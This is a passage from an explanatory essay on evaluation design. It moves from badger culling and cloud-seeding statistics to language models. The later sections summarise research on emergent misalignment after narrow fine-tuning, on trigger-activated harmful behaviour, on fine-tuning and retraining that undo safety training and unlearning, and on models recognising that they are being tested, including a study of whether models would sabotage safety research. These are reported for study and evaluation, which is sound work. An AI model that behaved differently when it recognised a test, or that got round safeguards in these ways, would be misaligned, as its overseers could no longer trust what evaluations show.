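| Alternative proposed by Torgerson and colleagues | −13.6% (−31.3 to +8.6) | +9.8% (−18.9 to +48.7) |
| Godfray and colleagues | −17.5% (−30.3 to −3.1) | – |

The critics are right that a β near zero is implausible, but their preferred model does not support a β of 1 either. It also adjusts for the length of observation, and it gives an estimate of 0.51 (0.32 to 0.70). The model omits the triplets, although the random draw took place within them. It also omits culling, because it scored better without it under a rule that penalises extra parameters. With 20 results, choosing a model this way can easily leave out a real effect of moderate size.

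The panel's data allow a simpler check that does not depend on β. The check is to divide each area's breakdowns during the trial by its breakdowns in the three years before, then divide the culled area's figure by that of its survey-only partner. The number of herds cancels out. In triplet H, for example, the culled area already had 2.2 times as many breakdowns per herd as its partner before the trial began, so the ratio of 2.4 during the trial is little evidence that culling made things worse.

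The resulting ratio is below 1 in eight of the ten triplets, and its geometric mean is 0.82, a reduction of 18 per cent. Swapping the two labels within triplets gives 1,024 possible assignments, of which 24 produce a mean ratio at least this far from 1 in either direction (p = 0.02). This calculation deserves less weight than a planned test because it was chosen after two decades of argument, but it suggests that the benefit inside the culled areas does not come only from the disputed model.

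The meaning of that benefit is less clear. Neither the original analysis nor the reanalysis by Torgerson and colleagues found an effect on confirmed and unconfirmed breakdowns combined. Torgerson and colleagues argue that unconfirmed herds should be counted because the skin test gives almost no false positives. Their interval for all breakdowns runs from a 22.7 per cent reduction to a 9.7 per cent increase, so it is also compatible with a benefit as large as the one found for confirmed breakdowns.

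The evidence of harm to neighbouring farms is much weaker. Before any adjustment, breakdown rates were higher next to the culled area than next to its partner in five triplets and lower in the other five. Across all ten, farms next to culled areas had about 10 per cent more breakdowns per herd. The estimate of 29 per cent therefore depends heavily on the model that Torgerson and colleagues dispute. The panel's reanalysis did not cover neighbouring land. Field evidence on how badgers behave after a cull is now the best reason to take the spillover seriously.

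### Designs that limit or measure spillover

The badger trial relied partly on distance between areas. Buffers protect the comparison if they are wider than the distance the effect travels, but they take up space. A circular area of 100 square kilometres occupies about 160 square kilometres with a 1.5 km margin, which keeps neighbouring areas 3 km apart. Researchers also miss spillover into a buffer unless they collect data there. The badger trial's scientists could detect possible harm only because they also counted breakdowns outside the culled areas.

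They also assigned whole areas to treatment instead of individual farms. Randomising farm by farm would have put culled and unculled farms side by side, with the same badgers moving between them. Assigning whole clusters lowers statistical power, because units in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes. The 20 areas in the main comparison contained 2,469 herds, or about 123 each. With a correlation of only 0.02 between herds in the same area, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 122 × 0.02 = 3.4, and the herds provide about as much information as 720 independent ones.

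Carry-over is spillover in time, an effect of treatment that lasts into a later period counted as untreated. The usual remedy is a washout, a gap long enough for the effect to fade before measurements resume. If an effect halves every day, comparing a treated day with the next day would show only half of the effect, while comparing it with a day four days later would show 94 per cent. But if every measurement then takes four days instead of one, the trial collects a quarter as many in the same time and its standard errors double.

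Some effects last too long for a washout. Mills and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the benefit inside the culled areas persisted for more than 78 months after culling ended, although an earlier analysis could no longer detect it by 2010. If the later result is right, a crossover trial of badger culling would have needed a gap of more than six years before the areas swapped treatments. The actual trial avoided this problem by keeping each area in one group throughout.

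Evaluators can measure spillover directly by randomly assigning regions to have none, half or all of their units treated, then randomly choosing which units to treat in the half-treated regions. Suppose that 20 per cent of animals become infected in regions without vaccination. In half-vaccinated regions, 10 per cent of vaccinated animals and 14 per cent of unvaccinated animals become infected. Comparing the two groups within the half-vaccinated regions suggests a benefit of 4 percentage points. Comparing each group with animals in the unvaccinated regions shows a benefit of 10 points for vaccinated animals and 6 points for unvaccinated animals.

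Badger vaccination seems to have this kind of helpful spillover. Godfray and colleagues describe an English field study in which vaccinating at least a third of the adults in a social group reduced the risk of infection for unvaccinated cubs by 79 per cent. They also report that vaccination does not make badgers range more widely. The main drawback of varying the share treated is that it requires many regions. With 30 regions and three levels of treatment, each level has only ten regions.

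### Training one behaviour and changing others

Spillover can occur between a language model's behaviours because they all depend on the same weights. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a narrow set of examples, can therefore change answers to unrelated questions. To find such effects, evaluators have to test behaviour that the training did not target, much as the badger scientists counted breakdowns outside the culled areas.

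In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

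In their comparison models, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the broad change, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The change therefore depended on the assistant supplying insecure code to someone who had not asked for it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, found similar effects after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, so the phenomenon isn't specific to programming.

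The researchers selected the questions, so the 20 per cent is not a rate for ordinary conversations. The effect was weaker in most of the other models they tried. An evaluator's test could easily have missed it. The fine-tuned model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone would have shown little change. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. That model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present, and almost never otherwise.

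Harmless training can also weaken earlier safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, on a public set of ordinary instructions and replies. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3 to about 16 per cent. Newer models may be more robust, but developers can't assume so without testing. By contrast, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a model that narrow fine-tuning had broadly corrupted.

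A developer who plans to train a model further should measure the effect of a safety intervention both before and after that training. This takes four models: with and without the intervention, each with and without the later training. Suppose the intervention cuts harmful answers from 10 to 2 per cent at first. After the later training, the rates are 12 per cent without the intervention and 9 per cent with it, so the effect has shrunk from 8 percentage points to 3. Testing only the final model would give the 9 per cent, but would not show how much the intervention still contributed. Each of the four models needs several training seeds, because the change in the effect is a difference between two differences, which is noisier than either one.

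### Removing a capability and testing whether it returns

Unlearning is training intended to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons, while leaving the rest intact. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested an unlearning method called RMU on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. The model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 64 to 31 per cent (random guessing would score 25). Its score on a test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point, so there was little sign that the effect had spread.

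A low score after unlearning can mean that the knowledge is gone, or that it remains in the weights but the model no longer produces it. Retraining helps distinguish the two. If a little training on data that contains none of the removed facts brings them back, they must still have been in the weights. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU, an unlearning method, had appeared to remove.

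In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested cases in which the retraining does cover the removed subject. They applied unlearning to a set of facts that could not be worked out from one another, then retrained the model on some of them. The model regained 88 per cent of its original accuracy on the rest. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that leading unlearning methods could be undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning, each a single update of the weights.

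When the retraining includes the tested facts, the evaluator needs a comparison model that never learned them. Suppose retraining raises an unlearned model's score from 31 to 55 per cent and the comparison model's from 25 to 30. About 5 points of the unlearned model's 24-point gain may be new learning, and the remaining 19 or so recovered knowledge.

Developers can also keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by filtering its original training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats from the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of later training on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of such text, over ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after the original training. Filtering has to happen before the original training, which makes it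 impractical for an existing model. The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt.

A safeguard that survives one round of retraining may not survive another. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to the test, including a different random seed, could defeat safeguards that had seemed durable. Evaluators should therefore repeat the retraining with several seeds and settings, and report how much training the safeguard withstood. The kinds of retraining to test depend on who will have the weights. A company that keeps them private can concentrate on the further training it plans or sells to customers, while one that publishes them has to consider retraining by people who want to restore the removed capability.

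## Evaluating treatment that was not randomised

Most cloud seeding takes place outside trials. GAO found active programmes in at least nine US states in 2024. Their operators choose which storms to seed, so seeded and unseeded storms differ even before seeding. An evaluator who knows how the operators chose can correct for this. Otherwise, the evaluator has to build a comparison from other places or earlier years, and most published claims about operational seeding rest on such comparisons.

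### Reweighting the operators' choices

Suppose that 100 wet storms bring 10 mm of rain each, 100 dry storms bring 4 mm each, and seeding does nothing. The operators seed 80 per cent of the wet storms and 20 per cent of the dry ones. Seeded storms then average 8.8 mm and unseeded storms 5.2 mm, a false gain of 69 per cent.

Inverse probability weighting removes this error. Let p be the probability that the operators seed a storm of a given kind. The method weights each seeded storm by 1/p and each unseeded storm by 1/(1 − p), so a storm counts more if the operators' decision was unusual for its kind.

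| Group | Wet storms (10 mm) | Dry storms (4 mm) | Mean rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, as recorded | 80 | 20 | 8.8 mm |
| Unseeded, as recorded | 20 | 80 | 5.2 mm |
| Seeded, weighted | 80 × 1.25 = 100 | 20 × 5 = 100 | 7 mm |
| Unseeded, weighted | 20 × 5 = 100 | 80 × 1.25 = 100 | 7 mm |

After weighting, both groups contain the same mixture of storms, and the false gain disappears.

Weighting works only if the records include the operators' reasons. For example, half of the wet storms might bring 12 mm and half 8 mm, and a skilled forecaster might seed 90 per cent of the wetter half and 70 per cent of the other. If the log records these storms only as "wet", weighting gives 7.1 mm for seeded storms and 6.5 mm for unseeded ones. The remaining false gain of nearly 10 per cent is as large as many of the gains claimed for seeding. To look for such a gap, analysts can apply the same weights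 to an upwind gauge that the seeding cannot reach. If its rainfall still differs between seeded and unseeded storms, the log is probably missing a reason.

Operators must also leave some storms of every kind unseeded. If they seed every wet storm, the records contain no unseeded wet storms, and weighting cannot make up for that. If they leave one wet storm in 100 unseeded, that storm counts 100 times, and anything unusual about it dominates the result. The reason for not seeding also matters. Storms left unseeded because a fault grounded the aircraft make a good comparison, since the fault has nothing to do with the clouds, but storms left unseeded because a forecaster had doubts about the clouds do not.

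### The thermostat problem

A controller that holds an outcome steady can make its own effect invisible. Suppose that an unheated house stays at the outdoor temperature and each kilowatt of heating warms it by 5 °C:

indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + 5 × heating.

With the thermostat set to 20 °C, the heater runs at 2 kW when it is 10 °C outside and at 4 kW when it is 0 °C. The house is at 20 °C in both cases, so anyone who looked only at the heating and the indoor temperature would conclude that doubling the heating did nothing.

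The estimate is even worse if the heater is undersized. If it supplies half the heat the house needs, the house is at 15 °C with 1 kW of heating on the milder day and at 10 °C with 2 kW on the colder one. Each extra kilowatt appears to cool the house by 5 °C, when it actually warms it by 5 °C. The same pattern can appear when a water authority pays for more seeding in dry years, or when a developer tightens a released model's filters whenever harmful answers increase.

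Recording the outdoor temperature helps only if the heating sometimes differs between equally cold days, and weighting requires the same condition. The surest remedy is to override the thermostat on randomly chosen days. An extra 0.2 kW on those days would make the house 1 °C warmer than on similar days without the extra heat.

### When treatment changes the next decision

Treatment often continues for months, and its early effects then influence later decisions. Imagine that a coin toss decides whether to seed in the first month of each rainy season. By mid-season the reservoir is low in 80 per cent of the seasons without this seeding and 40 per cent of those with it. Operators then seed in the second month of 75 per cent of the seasons with a low reservoir and 25 per cent of the others. The season ends with 40 units of water if the reservoir was low at mid-season and 60 if it was not, plus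 5 units if they seeded in the second month. (These effects are unrealistically large, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

Seeding in both months of every season would give an average of 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 + 5 = 57 units. Never seeding would give 44, so the true effect is 13 units.

| Analysis | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Compare seasons with seeding in both months and in neither | 3 units |
| Do the same, but only between seasons with the same mid-season level | 5 units |
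| Weight each season by its second-month decision | 13 units |

The simple comparison underestimates the benefit of seeding because the operators seeded mainly when the season was going badly. Including the reservoir level as a covariate, the usual regression correction, would remove the whole benefit of the first month's seeding. That seeding works by changing the reservoir level, and the regression would compare seasons with equal levels.

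Adjusting for the reservoir's level can add another error. A reservoir that is low despite seeding suggests a drier season than one that is low without seeding. If the dry weather lasts, the seeded season will end worse, and the seeding will look harmful.

Weighting avoids both errors because it uses the reservoir level to calculate each season's weight, without limiting the comparison to seasons with equal levels. Of every 100 seasons with seeding in the first month, 30 had a low reservoir and more seeding, and 15 had a higher reservoir and more seeding. Dividing these counts by 0.75 and 0.25, the probabilities of more seeding at each level, gives 40 and 60, which is the split between low and higher reservoirs that the first month's seeding produced. Long histories need a lot of data because the weights multiply with each decision. After ten decisions with even odds, a season that followed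 a given sequence has a weight of 1,024.

### Comparisons that don't need the operators' reasons

Many programmes never recorded why they seeded some storms and not others. In those cases, evaluators usually compare whole seasons or years, and there are several ways to estimate what would have happened without seeding.

| Method | Estimate of the untreated outcome | What it assumes | Check that can expose a failure |
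|---|---|---|---|
| Historical regression | A prediction from a control area, based on how the two areas' rainfall was related before treatment | The relation would have stayed the same | Fit it to some of the early years and predict the others |
| Target–control comparison | The target's untreated rainfall, scaled by the change in a control area | Both areas would have changed in the same proportion | Repeat it with two untreated areas |
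| Interrupted time series | The target's own earlier level and trend, extended forward | The trend would have continued and nothing else changed at the same time | Look for the same break in places the treatment could not reach |
| Synthetic control | A weighted mixture of untreated areas that matched the target before treatment | The mixture would have continued to match | Apply the method to each untreated area and see whether the treated one stands out |

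To build a synthetic control, an evaluator might find that 70 per cent of one valley's rainfall plus 30 per cent of another's matched the target area's rainfall for the 20 years before seeding began, and use that mixture to predict the target's later rainfall without seeding. The evaluator can then repeat the exercise for 19 untreated areas. If seeding had no effect, the treated area would still have the largest gap between actual and predicted rainfall one time in 20 by chance. This test needs many untreated areas, and one of the people GAO interviewed warned that they are becoming harder to find as seeding expands.

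Gabriel, who had analysed Israel 1, worked on these problems with Hsu and Changnon at the Illinois State Water Survey. In *Statistical Techniques and Key Issues for the Evaluation of Operational Weather Modification*, they explain that historical comparisons mostly have to use whole months or seasons, because nobody can pick out from old records the storms that today's operator would have chosen.

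They also point out that programmes often begin after several years of drought. Suppose a district normally gets 500 mm of rain a year and starts seeding after three years of 350 mm. If the baseline is those three years plus 17 normal ones, it averages 477.5 mm, and a return to normal looks like a gain of almost 5 per cent. If the baseline is the three dry years alone, the apparent gain is 43 per cent. Hsu and colleagues advise leaving out the few years before a programme starts. They have no similar remedy for the bias that arises from how programmes end. Clients tend to cancel seeding after poor early seasons, so the long records that evaluators study come disproportionately from programmes that had good early seasons.

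To test how well these methods detect an effect, they took 35 years of summer rainfall in Kansas, repeatedly picked five years at random, and increased the rainfall figures for those years. When the increase was 10 per cent, a double ratio of seasonal averages detected it 42 per cent of the time, and the best of their methods detected it 52 per cent of the time. Picking years at random made the test favourable, because real seeded years are usually consecutive. Rainfall can drift over decades, so ten consecutive seeded years may contain much less information than ten scattered ones.

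### Israel's operational programme

Israel seeded clouds routinely from 1975 to 2013. *Estimation of the effect of operational seeding on rain amounts in Israel* (Nirel and Rosenfeld, 1995) used historical regression, and Levin and colleagues cite its estimate as a gain of about 6 per cent for 1976 to 1990. Kessler, Cohen and Sharon later extended the analysis to 2002 for the Israeli authorities. Their regressions still showed some gain but their double ratios showed none, and they concluded that seeding was not adding to the total rainfall. Levin and colleagues calculated a double ratio of 1.00 for the whole period from 1949 to 2007.

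Levin and colleagues had to account for operators seeding almost every day of widespread rain and skipping most days of light rain. They kept only days on which at least three-quarters of the gauges recorded rain, which left 1,088 seeded and 1,301 unseeded days. They also calculated double ratios separately for different types of weather. The average was 1.03 under deep low-pressure systems and slightly below 1 in light disturbances, so differences in weather between seeded and unseeded days were probably not hiding a large effect.

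However, operators left too few rainy days unseeded for a good comparison within the programme. In the coastal control area, 1,620 mm of rain on unseeded days took about three years to accumulate before any seeding began, but one to two decades during the programme. The double ratio of 1.00 therefore relies heavily on data from earlier decades, and on the assumption that the relation between coastal and inland rain stayed the same.

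That relation varied even without seeding. Levin and colleagues divided the unseeded days into blocks with about 1,620 mm of coastal rain each. From block to block, the ratio of rain in the eastern Upper Galilee to rain on the coast ranged from 1.15 to 1.33, a difference of 16 per cent. Drift of that size could easily produce an estimate of 6 per cent, and could also hide a real gain that large.

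Rosenfeld objected that most of the unseeded days in Kessler's analysis came late in the season, when the mountains naturally get a larger share of the rain. That would make seeding look less effective than it was. In the data that Levin and colleagues used, seeded and unseeded days were each split about evenly before and after mid-January, so the objection does not explain their result. Rosenfeld's other objection concerned the disputed effect of pollution on mountain rain.

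The later studies used different methods and more years, so the fall in the estimates need not mean that seeding stopped working. But it does show that the size of the effect was still unsettled after nearly four decades of operations. Israel 4 could not determine the size of effects this small either.

### Rivers in the Sierra Nevada

The strongest results for operational seeding come from California. Silverman (2010), in *An evaluation of eleven operational cloud seeding programs*, compared the yearly flow of rivers in seeded watersheds with that of nearby unseeded rivers. He found increases in six of the eleven watersheds, all on the western, windward side of the mountains.

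River flow is much easier to predict than daily rain. Correlations between target and control rivers ranged from 0.92 to 0.99, and a correlation of 0.98 leaves only about 4 per cent of the variance unexplained, which made changes of a few per cent detectable. For the Kings River at Pine Flat Dam, for example, the 90 per cent interval for the change in flow ran from 1.3 to 6.6 per cent. Of the 26 gauges on the western side, 15 showed a statistically significant increase, compared with about one expected if seeding did nothing and the method were sound.

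The significance calculation is the weak point. Silverman tested the results by randomly reassigning which years counted as seeded, as the analysts of Israel 4 had done with storms. The storms in Israel had been seeded at random, but in California nearly all of the seeded years came after the unseeded ones. A gradual change in how two rivers responded to the weather, perhaps from a warmer climate or a change in the forests, could therefore produce a small p-value even if seeding had no effect.

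Estimates for the Tuolumne River are a reason to take that possibility seriously. The estimated increase was 2.4 to 7.5 per cent at Hetch Hetchy, the intended target, and −3.0 to +0.2 per cent farther downstream at La Grange Dam. Silverman suggests that water from streams with little or no seeding diluted the increase. But Hetch Hetchy supplies roughly 40 per cent of the flow at La Grange, so the increase downstream should still have been 1.0 to 3.1 per cent. Dilution alone cannot easily explain the lower estimate. The two estimates used partly different control rivers, and at least one of the predictions may be wrong.

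The same explanation works better for the San Joaquin. Mono and Pitman creeks, which had significant increases, supply less than a tenth of the river's flow. Even an increase of 8 or 9 per cent in both would raise the flow downstream by well under 1 per cent, too little to detect.

For three watersheds on the eastern side, Silverman added a version of the check on early years. He tested for a change in flow between 1948 and the start of each programme, and planned to treat any change as contamination from seeding upwind. He attributed an increase on the West Walker River to contamination, most likely from the Mokelumne programme, yet neither of the Mokelumne's own gauges showed an effect. This check cannot be used to distinguish contamination from a drift in the relation between the rivers' flows, because both would produce the same signal.

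A fairer test would use years before anyone seeded. The Kern River and its controls have records from 1935, and seeding there began in 1951, so an analyst could pretend that seeding started in 1943 and see whether the method finds an effect. The Kern's current programme also needs care because it began during the severe drought of 1977 and followed occasional seeding between 1951 and 1970. If the baseline includes those earlier seeded years, the analysis may understate the effect.

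Chemical evidence gives the Californian results some support. In the San Joaquin watershed, researchers found silver iodide from both aircraft and ground generators in the snow around Mono Creek, where flow had increased. Around Bear Creek, where flow had not increased significantly, they found only silver iodide from aircraft. With only two creeks, the match between the chemistry and the flow could be a coincidence, but a drifting relation between rivers would not produce this kind of evidence.

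### A claim of 20.8 per cent

Columbia News Service's *Cloud Seeding Bears Fruit in China, but Remains a Globally Controversial Practice* reports that seeding has made the dry Shiyang River basin in northwestern China wetter and greener. The figures come from *Evaluation of Aircraft Cloud Seeding for Ecological Restoration* (2025), by Wei Wang's team at the Civil Aviation Flight University of China. The team reported that aircraft seeding had raised April-to-October rainfall by an average of 20.8 per cent since 2010 (p < 0.001).

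The team used historical regression to predict rainfall in two seeded counties, Wuwei and Gulang, from rainfall in a control county, Yongchang, with one weather station in each. Yongchang lies upwind, which limits contamination from the seeding. But with only one control station, any local change in rainfall or measurement could bias the estimate. The small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation only if the relation between the stations stayed the same.

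The baseline also included some seeding. Rainfall records began in 1990, and the local government had run ground generators in the mountains upstream since 1995. If these generators increased rain at the target stations, the regression would understate the total effect of seeding. At best, the 20.8 per cent measures what aircraft added to an existing programme.

The monthly figures also look odd because the estimated gain was similar in July (5.4 mm) and April (6.8 mm), although the predicted natural rainfall was about 44 mm in July and only 15 mm in April. Seeding could in principle add nearly the same amount in wet and dry months, but so could some other change at the stations. The team could have tested for such a change by fitting the regression to the 1990s and using it to predict rainfall in the 2000s, when the aircraft had not yet arrived.

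The evidence for greening is weaker still. *Evaluation of Aircraft Cloud Seeding for Ecological Restoration* uses its control county only to estimate rainfall. It compares the basin's vegetation with the basin's own past, although Columbia News Service reported that the researchers compared it with a control area. The vegetation analysis is therefore an interrupted time series, and seeding was not the only change at about that time. The authorities introduced other restoration measures in 2007, when vegetation began to recover from its 2006 low. The team's headline increase runs from that low to the highest value in the series, in 2024, so it combines any real improvement with chance variation in a bad year and a good one.

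River water is a strong rival explanation in the lower basin. In *Impacts of inter-basin water transfer on azoic vegetation in Shiyang River Basin*, Li, Wang and colleagues report that yearly flow at one measuring point rose from 95 million cubic metres in 2000 to 287 million in 2020, as engineers brought in water from another basin. Groundwater near the river's terminal lake rose by an average of 1.1 metres. Vegetation improved much more within 2 km of the river than farther away. This points to river water, because extra rain would have fallen on both areas.

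Wang's team acknowledges that restoration policies may have contributed and that more control areas would have helped, but concludes that seeding played a decisive role. The data do not support that conclusion, although they do not rule out some effect on rainfall, of unknown size.

### Who evaluates, and what they record

GAO's 2024 assessment gives reasons to expect more claims like this one. Some seeding contracts require no independent evaluation and measure only inputs, such as the number of flights. Operators who evaluate their own work benefit from results that lead to another contract, and a researcher told GAO that some may report only positive results. Colorado requires annual estimates of effectiveness and a separate periodic evaluation, but Idaho's annual reports do not have to assess effectiveness.

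Careful analyses are less favourable. GAO cites a study of North Dakota's cloud-seeding programme that found an average gain of 3 per cent across nine comparisons between 1977 and 2018. Only two of the nine had p-values below 0.10. If the comparisons were independent and seeding had no effect, there would be a 23 per cent chance of getting at least two p-values that low.

Better records would help, because evaluators cannot weight storms by the operators' reasons for treating them unless someone recorded those reasons. US operators must report their activities to NOAA, but GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) found that NOAA was not giving the public fully useful, complete and transparent information.

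Operators could avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing some suitable storms to leave unseeded. Hsu and colleagues mention that a US advisory board recommended this for commercial programmes in 1978. If seeding adds 5 per cent to a storm's rain, leaving one storm in five unseeded loses about 1 per cent of the rain from suitable storms. This uneven split needs 56 per cent more storms than an even one to reach the same precision, but operational programmes last much longer than trials. If Israel had done this for 38 winters, at the later trial's rate of 29 units a year, it would have collected about 1,100 randomised units. The standard error would have been about 4 percentage points instead of 7, which is small enough to detect a 10 per cent increase with 80 per cent power.

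## Finding out whether a model recognises the test

People and some language models may behave differently in a test, whereas a storm yields the same rain whether or not anyone is evaluating the cloud seeding. Random assignment does not solve this, because the treated and untreated groups are both in the trial. The evaluator first has to find out whether the subjects recognise that they are in a trial, which is harder with a language model than with a person.

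### What the Hawthorne effect amounts to

The Hawthorne effect is named after a telephone factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers between 1924 and 1933. In the familiar story, output rose both when the researchers brightened the lighting and when they dimmed it, because the workers knew someone was observing them. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* reports that both the studies and the effect have attracted heavy criticism. Managers also supervised some of the workers intensively during the research, so observation was not the only thing that changed.

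*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure the effect, all but one in health research. Twelve reported some statistically significant evidence of it. Pooling the studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave an odds ratio of 1.17 (95 per cent interval 1.06 to 1.30). If half of people would do something when not being studied, this ratio implies that about 54 per cent would do it in a study. The five randomised trials, which had the strongest designs, gave a ratio of 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14), which is compatible with no effect.

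These averages mean little because the results varied so much. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that taking part in research can change behaviour, but the change depends heavily on the task and setting, and there may be no single Hawthorne effect. They suspect that researchers mostly invoke the effect afterwards, to explain a disappointing result. Evaluators of language models can misuse "the model knew it was a test" to explain disappointing results too.

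People who notice an observer do not always react. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, reviewed studies that filmed their participants. On average, 48 per cent of participants noticed the camera and 15 per cent said they had changed their behaviour because of it. The two averages come from different groups of studies, with widely varying results and a high risk of bias. Only two studies measured both whether participants noticed the camera and whether they changed their behaviour. In one, 80 per cent of those who noticed the camera reported a change. In the other, which measured behaviour objectively, fewer than 10 per cent changed.

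### Three properties with one name

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" for three different properties of a model. The model may be able to tell tests from deployment when asked. It may recognise a test unprompted while working on it. It may also act on that recognition, for example by refusing a request it would otherwise have carried out.

A model can identify a test when asked, recognise it unprompted, or change its behaviour because of it, and each of these can occur without the next. Suppose a model has to repair some software for a company with an implausible name. If asked whether the job is real, it might correctly answer that it is a test, even though the idea would not have come up otherwise. Or it might recognise the test immediately and still repair the software exactly as it would have for a customer. Saying that it has recognised the test is a further step, which *Disentangling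 Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates from both recognising the test and acting on it.

Recognising a test biases a safety result only if the model acts on that recognition. The measurements below cover whether a model can tell tests from deployment and whether it does so while working on a task. Finding out whether recognition changes the model's behaviour requires an experiment that alters the recognition, for instance by steering the model's activations.

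### Asking, searching and probing

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, sort existing measurements into three groups.

**Asking the model.** Evaluators can show the model one conversation and ask whether it comes from a test, or show it two and ask which one does. If they show one, they also need to measure how often the model mistakes real conversations for tests. A model that labels 60 per cent of tests and 55 per cent of real conversations as tests can hardly tell them apart. If they show two, a model gains no advantage from being quick to suspect a test, because exactly one of the two is a test.

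Asking a model whether it is being tested measures its ability to recognise a test when prompted. The answer cannot show whether the model recognised the test while it was working, because the question introduces the idea of a test. Research on people has the same difficulty. McCambridge and colleagues suggest that a researcher's questions may prompt people to think about something for the first time, and so change what they do. A model could also give a false answer.

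Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A second model can search this text for statements such as "this looks like a test", and people can check what it finds. Evaluators call recognition that the model writes down "verbalised". The search misses any recognition the model does not write down, and it is of little use when the developer keeps the reasoning hidden.

**Reading the activations.** As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score. To build one, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair suggested deployment ("You are talking to a real user") and the other suggested a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator"). Let a(x) be the activations at the last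 token of prompt x in a chosen layer, and let dᵢ and eᵢ be the deployment and evaluation prompts in pair i. The mean difference between them is

v = (1/n) × Σ [a(dᵢ) − a(eᵢ)],

where n is the number of pairs. Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ gives a direction of length 1, and the probe's score for a new prompt is the position of its activations along that direction:

score(x) = a(x) · v / ‖v‖.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (4, 2) for the deployment prompts and (1, 6) for the evaluation prompts. The difference between these averages is v = (3, −4), and dividing v by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). The average deployment prompt scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, and the average evaluation prompt scores −4.2. A new prompt with activations (2, 5) scores −2.8, which is closer to the evaluation prompts' average.

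Researchers can apply a probe to any prompt without relying on the model's own answers. But the probe responds to anything that varies along its direction, not only recognition of the test, and a difference in the activations may not affect the model's behaviour.

### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

A model can recognise a test because the task is unusual, or because something around the task looks fake, such as an unnatural user or a tool that returns implausible results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separated these two kinds of cue in a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

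The institute tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each played a research assistant inside an AI company. Another model played the user and invented the results of every computer command. With little guidance, it often invented unconvincing results, so the team built a simulator that copied how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, communicates with its tools.

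The team then compared three sets of conversations.

| Conversations | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's own everyday use of Claude Code | Ordinary | Real |
| Summaries of those same tasks, run in the simulator | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Opportunities to sabotage safety research | Unusual | Simulated |

The first two rows are designed to differ only in the environment. When shown one conversation from each and asked which was the test, most Claude models did worse than chance. The best, Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 for guessing. The simulator therefore removed most of the cues in the environment.

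This comparison has weaknesses. Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real conversations, while each model judged simulated conversations it had produced itself, so differences in writing style could have helped or misled it. The institute's staff also test AI models, so evaluations may come up more often in their everyday work than in other people's, which would make real conversations look like tests.

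All the models the team asked still rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than the real conversations, often citing the sensitive, high-stakes situation. A better simulator would not remove this cue. Few companies currently give models such tasks in real use, so it is reasonable for a model to suspect a test.

Souly and colleagues point out that this kind of recognition would do less harm if deployment contained the same tasks. A model that suspects a test whenever it sees a sensitive research task would then suspect one just as often in real work, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative. This holds only if the tasks match. Even if the model meets 100 such tasks in tests for every one in deployment, and so has good reason to treat each as a test, the test results still describe the rare real case if its suspicion is equally strong there.

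The team also searched for mentions of a test, including hypothetical ones. Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the team could not read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it never considered the possibility. Models that mentioned a test did not always believe they were in one, as they often went on to do the work and later reasoned as though the situation was real.

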